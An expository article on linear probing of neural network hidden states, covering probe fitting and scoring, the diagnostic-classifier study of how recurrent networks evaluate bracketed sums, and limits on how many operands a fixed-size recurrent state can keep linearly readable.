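# Linear probes for operand values in recurrent hidden states, and what diagnostic probing can show

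## What is a linear probe, and what does it measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the network to produce the right outputs without specifying what those numbers should stand for. A linear probe is a tool for finding out what they encode. A researcher picks a quantity, such as the first number in an addition problem, and fits a linear regression or linear classifier to predict it from the list of numbers alone. If the predictions hold up on problems left out of the fitting, the quantity can be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. This does not show that the network uses the quantity, and much of the literature on probing is a debate about how to establish that it does.

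### Hidden states

The list of numbers that a network holds at one point in its processing is its hidden state. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token (a word, digit or symbol) at a time, the hidden state is also the network's only memory. At step $t$ the network combines the state from the previous step with the new input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ and its weights are the same at every step, and $h_t$ always has the same size. The simplest version, which appears among the models of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, is

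$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here the matrix $W$ multiplies the input, the matrix $U$ multiplies the old state, $b$ is a constant vector, and the function tanh maps each entry of the sum to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose such a network reads "3 + 5 =". When it reaches the equals sign, it read the 3 three updates ago and can no longer access that input. Any information it retains about the 3 must therefore be in the current state, which has 15 entries in the networks of Hupkes and colleagues.

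Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to each vector. Attention lets later tokens draw on the vectors of earlier ones. Identifying a hidden state in a transformer therefore requires both a layer and a token position. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) probed three language models with 28 or 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, always at the final equals sign, just before the answer begins. Even if a transformer has no trace of the 3 at that position, attention can still draw on the vector at the 3's own position, whereas a recurrent network has no such second copy.

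Looped transformers bring recurrence back in another direction. They apply one block of layers several times over, so that the state recurs over depth and not along the sequence. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, give the general form:

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_R)$$

$P$ prepares the input, $F_\theta$ is the repeated block, and $G$ turns the state after $R$ loops into a prediction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a model whose repeated block has four layers. At every loop, the block receives the embedded input and its own previous state. This closely matches the recurrent update above, except that the input stays the same across loops and the first state is random. A researcher can attach a probe after each loop to follow a value across loops.

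### A probing study, step by step

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) ran a typical probing study. They chose to probe for the two numbers in questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", using numbers of 2 to 10 digits and a thousand entries for each length. They then ran the questions through three language models, two from the LLaMA-2 family and Mistral-7B, and saved the hidden states at every layer and token position.

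From that point the network is frozen, so the probe's errors don't change its weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers for this reason, since they take readings at many places without changing what they measure. Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of the data, kept 10% for validation, and scored on the remaining 10%. Held-out data matters because a regression on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights, enough to fit a good deal of noise in a few thousand examples.

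For a number with a magnitude, the usual probe is ridge regression. Stack the hidden states as rows of a matrix $H$ and the true values in a vector $y$. The probe is the set of weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Hw - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights to reduce overfitting to chance patterns in the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a more careful method, which tries at least twenty values and picks the best by cross-validation within the training set. Zhu and colleagues predicted $\log_2$ of each number instead of the number itself because their numbers ranged from tens to billions.

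For a value from a short list, such as a single digit, the usual probe is a logistic classifier:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Each row of $W$ gives one candidate digit a score, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting the probe minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability the probe assigns to the correct digit, usually with the same kind of penalty on the weights. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

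Choosing between regression and classification means guessing how the network encodes the number. Regression looks for one direction in the space of hidden states along which the values lie in order, and it penalizes near misses less than large errors. A classifier only needs the states for each digit to be separable from the rest, in any order, and it counts 4 and 9 as equally wrong when the answer is 3. Some probes combine the two approaches. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports ridge probes, fitted on three quarters of 12,000 additions, that predict where a number falls on a circle on which 9 sits next to 0. The predicted last digit is the one whose point on the circle is nearest to the probe's output.

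### Reading the scores

Regression probes come with an R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean $\bar{y}$ has an R² of 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data. R² depends on how widely the values spread, so it can be high even when many predictions are imprecise. Zhu and colleagues found high R² at every layer, yet the predicted number came within 1% of the true one less than half the time. This is possible because, on a log scale, nearly all the variation among numbers of 2 to 10 digits comes from their length. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that recovers only the number of digits already has an R² of about 0.99.

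Accuracy, the share of correct answers from a classifier, has its own trap, which is the most common answer. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, sorted into eight bins, from a single vector for the sentence. Always choosing the largest bin gives 20.1%. Against that, the 82% to 87% that they got from the states of a recurrent network is a strong result, and so, less obviously, is the 45% to 65% from a plain average of word vectors. The comparison can also go the other way. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, reports a probe for the last digit of a number in a word problem that scored 40.8%. With ten digits to choose from, that looks like four times chance. It was exactly the rate of always guessing the most common digit in the data, so the probe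 had found nothing. (Beating the majority class is only the lowest bar; untrained networks and random labels supply stricter ones.)

### Why the probe is linear

A more flexible probe would often score higher than a linear one. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports the argument that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. Most people who probe for operands still use linear models.

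A strong probe may compute a quantity that the network itself has not computed. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model because they wanted it to read out what was already in the state, not carry out complex computations of its own. A linear probe cannot multiply two numbers that a state holds separately, but it can add them, which is a problem in a study of addition. If weights $w_a$ recover the first operand from the state and weights $w_b$ recover the second, then $w_a + w_b$ recovers their sum, whether or not the network has added them.

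The second reason is that the rest of the network also takes in the hidden state through linear maps. In the simple recurrent update, the old state enters the next step through the product $U h_{t-1}$, and each row of $U$ computes a weighted sum of the state's entries, as a linear probe does. Transformers also pass information on through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that these linear connections force features into a linearly readable form, and they tested this by removing one. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. It reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe for the answer on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs the network learned a circular code for the numbers, and there the linear probe succeeded. A linear probe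 is therefore a fair guide to what a later linear map could extract from the state, but a poor guide when the next step is nonlinear. Linear probes also miss some codes in ordinary networks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric, onion-like layers.

A linear probe's score therefore reflects how information is arranged in a layer more than how much the layer contains. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes for the object in a photograph improved almost steadily with depth in ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 99% error on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they list. The layers made information that was already in the pixels easier to extract with a weighted sum.

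### Present, readable, computed, used

Given the prompt "3 + 5 =", one might make four different claims about the 3 and the hidden state at the equals sign.

An operand's value is *present* in a hidden state if the state depends on that value. For example, if we change a 3 in the prompt to a 4 and keep every other token the same, any difference between the two states comes from that digit. The digit counts as present even if the difference is tiny or mixed with the effects of the rest of the prompt.

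The first operand of an addition is *readable* if a linear probe fitted on other additions predicts it better than the baselines. Probes do this easily on bare additions, and Merin's probes predict both operands with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in language models. In varied word problems, however, an ordinary probe can mostly miss a digit at the last token even though the hidden state there contains it.

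A value is *computed* if the network worked it out from its inputs. The 3 in "3 + 5 =" is not computed, because it appears in the prompt and the network only has to carry it along. The 8 would be computed, and so would the 3 in "(1 + 2) + 5 =", if the network, not the probe, did the addition.

Last, the 3 is *used* if changing it inside the state changes the output accordingly. If we replace the part of the state that encodes 3 with the corresponding part from "4 + 5 =", the answer should change from 8 to 9. If it stays at 8, that is evidence against use at that position, though a second copy of the 3 elsewhere could also explain the result. If the answer becomes nonsense, we can conclude only that the edit did damage.

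If the network uses a value, that value must be present. A value that a probe can read must also be present, unless the probe can infer it from something else in the data (if the second operand were always two more than the first, a probe could get the 3 from the 5). But a readable value is not necessarily used. Zhu and colleagues could read an operand at every token after it, but replacing the states at tokens other than the numbers and the last token had almost no effect on the answer. Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between readability and use on a larger scale, with a somewhat different set of four tests: whether a quantity is decodable, what geometric shape it forms, whether that shape belongs to it or to a related quantity, and whether the output depends on the shape. They ran these tests on combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. With the states left unprocessed,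 the quantity was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations. Across all preprocessing settings, they could determine which quantity the shape belonged to in 1,330 combinations, and 46 of those passed all four tests. They consider that count conservative because a combination has to clear every threshold, but it would have to be far higher to close the gap with decodability.

### Origins and present uses

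Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Within about a year, several others had arrived at much the same idea. Adi and colleagues used what they called auxiliary prediction tasks to study vectors for whole sentences. Alain and Bengio fitted a classifier at every layer of image classifiers and introduced the term "probe". Hupkes and colleagues studied recurrent networks that solve nested arithmetic. They used the term "diagnostic classifier" for a probe that has to predict, at every step of the sequence, the value the network should hold if a hypothesis about its method is correct.

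In 2026 probes are used for both research and monitoring. In research they are mostly a first step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend using them to generate hypotheses that interventions then test, and warn against basing causal claims on them. For monitoring, Google runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifier models as a safeguard. Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. The model already produces its hidden states, so a probe adds little more than one multiplication. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. A probe that reliably detects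 dangerous requests from the hidden states is useful for monitoring whether or not the model relies on the direction the probe found.

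## How did diagnostic classifiers reveal the way a recurrent network does arithmetic?

Hupkes and colleagues used probes to test for a whole procedure, rather than for one quantity at one point in the processing, as an operand probe does. They trained small recurrent networks on sums with brackets and wrote down two procedures that would give the right answers. They then worked out which number each procedure would have in memory after every token, and checked how well a linear probe could recover each series of numbers from the hidden states. One series fitted far better than the other.

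The same group had published a first version, *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016), a year earlier. Hupkes took the analysis further in her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020). The three accounts agree on the main result but explain its largest misfit differently.

### The task and the networks

The networks learned a miniature language of 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. A negative number such as −3 is a single word. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, and an expression's meaning is its value, so (10 − (5 + 3)) means 2. The position of the brackets matters because of the subtraction. For example, ((10 − 5) + 3) has the same numbers and operators in the same order but means 8.

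Hupkes and colleagues sorted the expressions by how many numbers they contain. They trained the networks on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, using 3,000 of each length, and tested them on every length from one to nine. Lengths three, six, eight and nine were new to the networks, and the last two were longer than anything in training. An expression with nine numbers has 33 tokens because it also contains eight operators and sixteen brackets.

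The experiment used 20 simple recurrent networks (SRNs) and 20 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, each trained from its own starting weights on its own sample of expressions. Each token was a two-dimensional vector, and the hidden state had 15 dimensions. After the last token, a linear output layer computed the network's answer as a weighted sum of the 15 hidden values. Training reduced the squared error of this answer and gave no feedback on the intermediate steps.

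The SRN recomputes its whole state at every token. A GRU first computes a candidate for the new state and then lets in more or less of it, separately for each entry. Two sets of gates control this. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from its previous state and the current token. The reset gates set how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gates blend the old state with the candidate:

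$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of update gates, $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An entry keeps its old value when its update gate is 1, takes the candidate's value when the gate is 0, and moves halfway to the candidate's value when the gate is 0.5. Because the gates depend on the token, a GRU can in principle keep a stored number unchanged through brackets and change it at the next number.

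Most of the GRUs generalised well. Their error rose slowly with length, and Hupkes saw no jump at the lengths that were missing from training. Three of the 20 simple recurrent networks (SRNs) already failed on expressions with three numbers. In an extended abstract with the same title as the full paper, Hupkes and Zuidema (2018) concluded that SRNs cannot find a general solution to this task. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 runs at one size, and the full paper leaves open what the other 17 had learned. For her dissertation, Hupkes added 20 LSTMs, an older gated design, which generalised much as the GRUs did. The best SRN still had a larger error than the average gated network.

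Hupkes and colleagues then tried to work out how the best GRU got its answers. Plotting the 15 entries of its hidden state over time gave some hints. Two entries changed sharply whenever the network should have switched between adding and subtracting, but the output layer gave one of them almost no weight. Such plots also miss anything that the network spreads over several entries, and nobody can read them for thousands of expressions.

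### Two strategies and the values they store

The recursive strategy works out the inner brackets first. At each opening bracket, it puts the current subtotal and the pending operator on a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed, and starts again from zero. At each closing bracket, it removes the last subtotal and operator and combines them with the bracket's result.

The cumulative strategy keeps one running total throughout the expression, adding or subtracting each number as soon as it arrives. A stored mode, plus or minus, determines which operation it uses. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it. In effect, this strategy removes the brackets as it reads, so it treats (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) as 5 − 2 + 3 − 7.

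Hupkes works through this expression token by token:

| Token | Recursive: subtotal | Recursive: subtotals on the stack | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
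| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | empty | −1 | + |

After the 3, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of 2 − 3. The cumulative strategy holds 6, because the first minus sign applies to the whole bracket containing 2 − 3, so the 3 is added. Both strategies end at −1, so the final answers alone cannot distinguish them, but their stored values differ at eight of the thirteen tokens.

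How much the two strategies disagree depends on the shape of the expression. In a fully left-branching expression, such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2), all the opening brackets come before the first number. The recursive strategy therefore puts only zeros on its stack, and its subtotal equals the running total at every token, so expressions of this shape cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. In a fully right-branching expression, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))), the recursive strategy starts a new subtotal before almost every number. Its subtotals after the five numbers are 3, 4, 5, 1 and −2, while the running totals are 3, 7, 2, 1 and 4.

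The recursive strategy also needs more memory than the cumulative one. By the end of a right-branching expression with nine numbers, it has seven unfinished subtotals on its stack, and a GRU would have to fit these and the saved operators into the 15 entries of its hidden state. The cumulative strategy stores only one running total and a list of pluses and minuses.

### What the probes found

Hupkes and colleagues saved the GRU's state after every token and fitted separate linear probes to predict the recursive subtotal, the running total and the mode. Each probe takes only the current state as input and applies the same weights at every step, so it can score well only if the network holds the quantity in much the same form throughout the expression.

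The running total was much easier to predict. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted running totals correlated with the true ones at 0.95, while the correlation for the recursive subtotals was 0.52. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 90% and 27% of the variance. Correlation ignores constant offsets and differences of scale, so the predicted running totals rise and fall with the true values but may still be some way off. The two strategies store the same values wherever an expression branches to the left, so the recursive probe would get some of its targets right even on a purely cumulative network. The 0.52 is therefore not evidence that the network is partly recursive.

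The probe for the mode had an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine. This is well above the accuracy of always guessing the more common mode, which would be right at least half the time. The mode is also the more interesting success in one respect, because no input token states it and the network was never trained to output it. A minus sign can switch the network to subtracting or back to adding, depending on everything before it.

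Veldhoen and colleagues reported relatively high errors in some cases that should have been easy: the running total on expressions with a single number, where the total is that number, and the mode on expressions with two numbers. They took this as a sign that the network departs from the strategy at some points.

The predicted totals also changed differently from the true ones. Under the cumulative strategy, the total changes only when a number arrives and stays flat through operators and brackets, which make up 24 of the 33 tokens in a nine-number expression. The probe's output changed at every token. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the network takes in each number gradually. This is plausible because a GRU update gate between 0 and 1 moves an entry of the hidden state only part of the way to its new value. The network may also hold its total steady along a direction in the state space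 that the probe has recovered imperfectly, so that every bracket and operator slightly changes the probe's output. We can't tell from the trajectories alone which explanation is right.

### The misfit on right-branching expressions

The probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions and worst on fully right-branching ones, where the GRU's own answers were also much less accurate. The good fit on left-branching expressions can't favor either strategy, because the two cannot differ there, and the fit was worst where they differ most. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes mainly from the many expressions that branch both ways.

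In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues thought the strategy predicted the network's failure on right-branching expressions. They argued that a network can process a left-branching expression locally but has to carry a larger stack for a right-branching one. A year later, the same three researchers concluded that left-branching expressions should be harder under this strategy, because it has to restore a saved mode after almost every number. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number, so the saved modes never affect the result. The full paper did not explain the discrepancy between this prediction and the network's failure.

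Hupkes proposed an explanation in her dissertation. The network may save something only when a minus sign comes directly before an opening bracket. Left-branching expressions never contain that combination, so the stack would stay almost empty. Right-branching expressions with minus signs contain it often, and the network would have more to store each time.

This version of the strategy requires a network to track whether it is inside a subtracted bracket, and how many brackets must close before it is out again. At the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the network is inside such a bracket, and two brackets must close before it is out. The procedure that saves the mode at every bracket doesn't require tracking either of these. Hupkes fitted probes for both, and the probes did very well on nearly all the gated networks.

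That supports the refinement, though she formed it after seeing the misfit and tested it on the same kind of networks. The refinement also implies that right-branching expressions with only plus signs should be easy for both the network and the probes. Comparing these with right-branching expressions full of minus signs would test the refinement more directly than another probe would.

Hupkes found that a probe's weights can be a misleading guide to how a network stores information. The probe for being inside a subtracted bracket put large weights on several of the 15 entries in the hidden state, which suggested that the network had spread the information across them. Hupkes then tested each entry in turn by setting all the other weights to zero. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single entry predicted the feature almost perfectly.

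### Probing the gates

A linear probe suits the GRU's hidden state, which feeds a linear output layer, but a gate affects the rest of the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function. Hupkes and colleagues therefore suggested a nonlinear probe for gates, but warned about its flexibility. The network spreads two-entry token vectors over many more entries, and a flexible probe could exploit that expansion to work out features that the network never uses.

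Hupkes probed the gates of the best GRU and found that they carried good information about subtracted brackets and about how many brackets had yet to close, less about the mode, and very little about the running total. This fits the gates' function, since regulating what enters memory does not require the total. At least in this network, the probes decoded every feature more accurately from the update gates than from the reset gates.

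### How strong the inference is

Hupkes and colleagues took the high scores to show that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy. They also held that a low score suggests the information is absent, which is harder to defend. Their best protection against a misleading probe was to compare hypotheses. A single accuracy of, say, 0.9 is hard to interpret because the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. When two probes of the same kind read the same states, the probes' own ability is no longer an obvious explanation for a large gap between their scores. Hupkes recommends comparing hypotheses for this reason in her dissertation.

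The comparison does not entirely remove the problem, because one target may be easier to decode for reasons unrelated to training. The running total is the signed sum of all the numbers so far, and a linear probe can do some of that adding itself. In the recursive subtotal, numbers drop out at one bracket and return at another, which no fixed weighted sum can reproduce. On the other hand, any recurrent network retains some trace of its latest input, and in right-branching expressions the recursive subtotal is mostly just the latest number. It is hard to say in advance which target these effects favour overall. The study did not run the same probes on a GRU with untrained weights, which would have measured this.

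Some of the linear readability also comes from training. The output layer is itself a linear readout of the hidden state, trained to give the correct value after the last bracket, where the running total equals the answer. If the network has low error, training therefore already guarantees that a linear probe can predict the total from the final state. The recursive subtotal also equals the answer at that point, so probing the final state can't show which strategy the network uses. The informative states are those in the middle of an expression, where the loss did not directly constrain what a linear readout should find. Even there, the setup may favour a cumulative solution, since the simplest way to have the right sum along the output direction at the end may be to build it up along that direction from the start. One could check this by applying the network's own output layer to the intermediate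 states, without fitting a new probe. If the readings follow the running total, the network stores the total in the same form it uses for the final output.

These results don't show that the GRU uses the running total. To show that, Hupkes and colleagues would have had to change the stored value and observe the effect on the answer, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) did in *PLOT* for the carried digits in a 16-unit GRU that adds binary numbers.

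Hupkes also acknowledges that the method can only test hypotheses the researcher has thought of. The cumulative strategy outperformed one alternative, but this left other hypotheses open. Her own refinement is an example, since it keeps the same running total and the same mode and differs only in how the network arrives at the mode.

### Later tests of rival strategies

Researchers have since applied the same idea to transformers and added interventions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that track the order of a few objects through a series of reshufflings. This is like keeping a running total, except that the model updates an arrangement instead of a number. Before probing, they derived the results that a linear probe for the current arrangement would give under each of several algorithms.

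If a model applies one reshuffling per layer, then after layer $l$ the probe should succeed on the first $l$ positions of the sequence, and its accuracy should grow linearly with depth. If a model instead combines neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, the state at layer $l$ would cover the last $2^l$ reshufflings, and the probe's accuracy should roughly double with each layer until it reaches its maximum. Li and colleagues made similar predictions for activation patching, in which they replaced hidden states with states from another sequence and observed the output.

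Across different model sizes, designs and kinds of pretraining, Li and colleagues found the combining algorithm or a variant of it, and no sign that any model worked through the reshufflings one at a time. The variant first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They knew of no earlier proposal of this variant, so comparing the models only with algorithms already in the literature would have missed it.

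In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They then intervened on each layer to test whether it holds the three numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. For example, while the model computes 1 + 2 + 3, they might replace part of a layer's state with the corresponding part from 4 + 5 + 6. If that part holds the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should change from 6 to 12, which is 9 + 3.

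Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be swapped on its own in this way, and at layer 11 only the full sum could. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some problems and wrong for others. The hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first did best, probably because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, so at the second number it can use the first but not the third. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model does not move from one step of the addition to the next at a definite layer, and that the same layer can hold different quantities for different inputs. A single procedure therefore describes such a network only approximately, as the cumulative strategy did for the GRU.

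## How long does an operand stay readable in a recurrent state?

A network that keeps a running total can discard the numbers it has added, so a probe for an early operand can fail even if the network gets every answer right. When a task requires the operands themselves, the fixed-size state limits how much information about them the network can keep. For a linear network, we can calculate exactly how much a linear probe can recover.

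### Each input needs its own direction

Without its tanh and its constant, the simple recurrent update becomes linear:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a single number, $h_t$ has $N$ entries (also called units), $A$ is an $N \times N$ matrix and $B$ is a vector with $N$ entries. If the state starts at zero, substituting the equation into itself gives

$$h_t = B x_t + AB x_{t-1} + A^2B x_{t-2} + \dots$$

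Each input adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the input's value, to the state. The vector is $B$ for the newest input and $A^kB$ for the one from $k$ steps ago. To read that older input exactly, a probe needs weights $w$ with $w \cdot A^kB = 1$ and $w \cdot A^jB = 0$ for every other $j$, so that the other inputs cancel out. Such weights exist only if $A^kB$ is not a weighted sum of the other vectors. At most $N$ vectors with $N$ entries can be linearly independent, so linear probes can read at most $N$ independently varying inputs exactly. A token that is the same in every problem, such as the equals sign, does not count toward this limit, because it shifts every state by the same amount and the probe's constant term can cancel the shift.

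Take a network with a single unit that halves its old value at each new number. After reading $a$ and then $b$, it holds

$$h = b + 0.5a$$

Reading 3 and then 5 gives 6.5, but so does 7 and then 3, or 1 and then 6. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent and both have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of $h$ is then $1.25\sigma^2$. With only one number to predict from, the R² of the best linear probe is the squared correlation:

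$$R^2_b = \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 1.25\sigma^2} = 0.8, \qquad R^2_a = \frac{(0.5\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 1.25\sigma^2} = 0.2$$

The two scores add up to 1 for any decay factor. A slower decay only moves some of the score from $b$ to $a$. With no decay, the unit holds $a + b$, and each operand has an R² of 0.5. We would therefore expect an R² of 0.5 for each operand from a unit that stores only the sum.

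A second unit with a different decay makes both operands exactly readable. If the second unit keeps a fifth of its old value, the state is

$$h_1 = b + 0.5a, \qquad h_2 = b + 0.2a$$

Subtracting gives $h_1 - h_2 = 0.3a$, so $a = (h_1 - h_2)/0.3$ and $b = h_1 - 0.5a$. After the inputs 3 and 5, the units hold 6.5 and 5.6, and dividing their difference of 0.9 by 0.3 recovers the 3. If the second unit also had a decay factor of 0.5, it would be a copy of the first. With a factor of 0.49, the operands would be exactly readable in theory, but the probe would have to multiply the difference by 100, along with any noise or rounding error in it.

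### Memory capacity

The sum of these scores has a name in research on echo state networks. These are recurrent networks with random input and recurrent weights that never change, where training adjusts only a linear output layer. Training one amounts to fitting a linear probe to an untrained network. Jaeger (2002), in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, fed such networks random numbers and trained a separate output for each delay $k$ to reproduce the input from $k$ steps earlier. The memory capacity is the sum of the R² values over all delays:

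$$MC = \sum_k R^2_k$$

If the inputs are independent, their R² values add up to at most $N$, the number of units. We can replace the $N$ entries of the state with $N$ uncorrelated weighted sums of them, each with variance 1, without changing a linear probe's R². The R² for an input is then the sum of its squared correlations with these $N$ weighted sums. Because the inputs are independent, each weighted sum's squared correlations with all the inputs add up to at most 1, so the total is at most $N$.

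The argument requires independent inputs but not a linear network. If $a$ always equalled $b$, a single unit holding $b$ would score 1 for both. The limit applies only to linear probes. With a decay factor of 0.1, a unit that reads 3 and then 5 would hold 5.3, which shows both digits, but the linear R² for the first digit would be about 0.01.

Jaeger also reports that a random linear network reaches the full capacity of $N$ with probability one. In *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) show that the capacity of a linear network equals the number of independent vectors among the directions above, $B, AB, \dots, A^{N-1}B$. Their simplest example is a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next, so the state lists the latest $N$ inputs and each input is perfectly readable until it leaves the chain.

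Most networks lose their inputs more gradually. Jaeger tested a random network of 20 tanh units on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, once with input weights of ±0.1 and once with weights a hundred times smaller. Converting his test errors to R² gives:

| Delay | R² with input weights of ±0.1 | R² with input weights of ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.52 | above 0.999 |
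| 20 | −0.44 | 0.92 |

An input from 20 steps earlier was unreadable with the larger input weights. Small input weights keep each unit close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. Jaeger found more generally that memory capacity falls as a network becomes more nonlinear.

Numerical precision also affects capacity. A random linear network with 400 units should have a capacity of 400, but Jaeger measured about 120 and attributed the loss to rounding errors that build up with delay. Adding a little noise to the state greatly reduced the capacity. A network whose matrix $A$ rotates the state almost without shrinking it came close to 400.

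When Jaeger scaled that matrix down slightly, so that the state shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, the total stayed near 400 but its distribution changed. Some inputs were partly readable after far more than 400 steps, while even the latest input had an R² of only about 0.5. Slow forgetting can make recent inputs harder to read because older inputs mix with them. In a ring of 400 units, for example, an input returns after 400 steps to the unit where it started, still at 67% of its original size, and mixes with the new input arriving there.

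Ballarin and colleagues argue that gaps such as the one between 120 and 400 are numerical artefacts, and that many studies have tuned network designs to fix a shortfall that does not exist in exact arithmetic. This is a fair criticism of using memory capacity to compare designs. But a probe fitted to saved hidden states also uses rounded numbers, so 120 is closer to what it would recover.

The measure has a more serious problem for nonlinear networks. In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) proved that the same network can have a capacity of 1 or $N$ depending only on the scale of its inputs. They used random inputs of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ and an activation function that is linear near zero and flat far from it. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the network behaves like a linear one and has capacity $N$, but with a large enough $\sigma$ each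 new input pushes every unit to its maximum or minimum, which erases everything before it and reduces the capacity to 1. They conclude that memory capacity has "no practical value" for comparing networks. The upper bound of $N$ still holds, but how close a network comes to it depends on the inputs. A probe's score for an operand at some delay therefore applies only to numbers on the scale tested.

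By the same bound, the GRU that solved bracketed sums could hold nine independent numbers in linearly readable form in its 15-entry state, but not the operators and brackets as well. It therefore could not have stored a linearly readable copy of the whole expression and evaluated it at the end.

### Where Mamba keeps its memory

State-space models such as Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, return to the linear recurrence but let its coefficients depend on the current token. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, give a form that covers most recent linear designs:

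$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, one gate value, $\Delta_t$, controls both the decay and the writing. As Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) explain in *Beyond State Capacity*, a high gate value nearly resets the state and writes the current token into it, while a low value leaves the state mostly as it was. Instead of the fixed factor of 0.5 in the one-unit example, the layer calculates a new factor for each token. If the gate is near zero at the plus sign, the first operand stays in the state almost unchanged.

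Linear attention, another member of this family, stores each value $v_i$ with a key vector $k_i$ by adding their outer product to a matrix. A later query $q$ retrieves the sum of all stored values, each weighted by $k_i \cdot q$. To retrieve one value without interference, the query must be orthogonal to every other key. As with the probe weights above, this condition limits the number of values that queries can retrieve without interference to the number of entries in a key.

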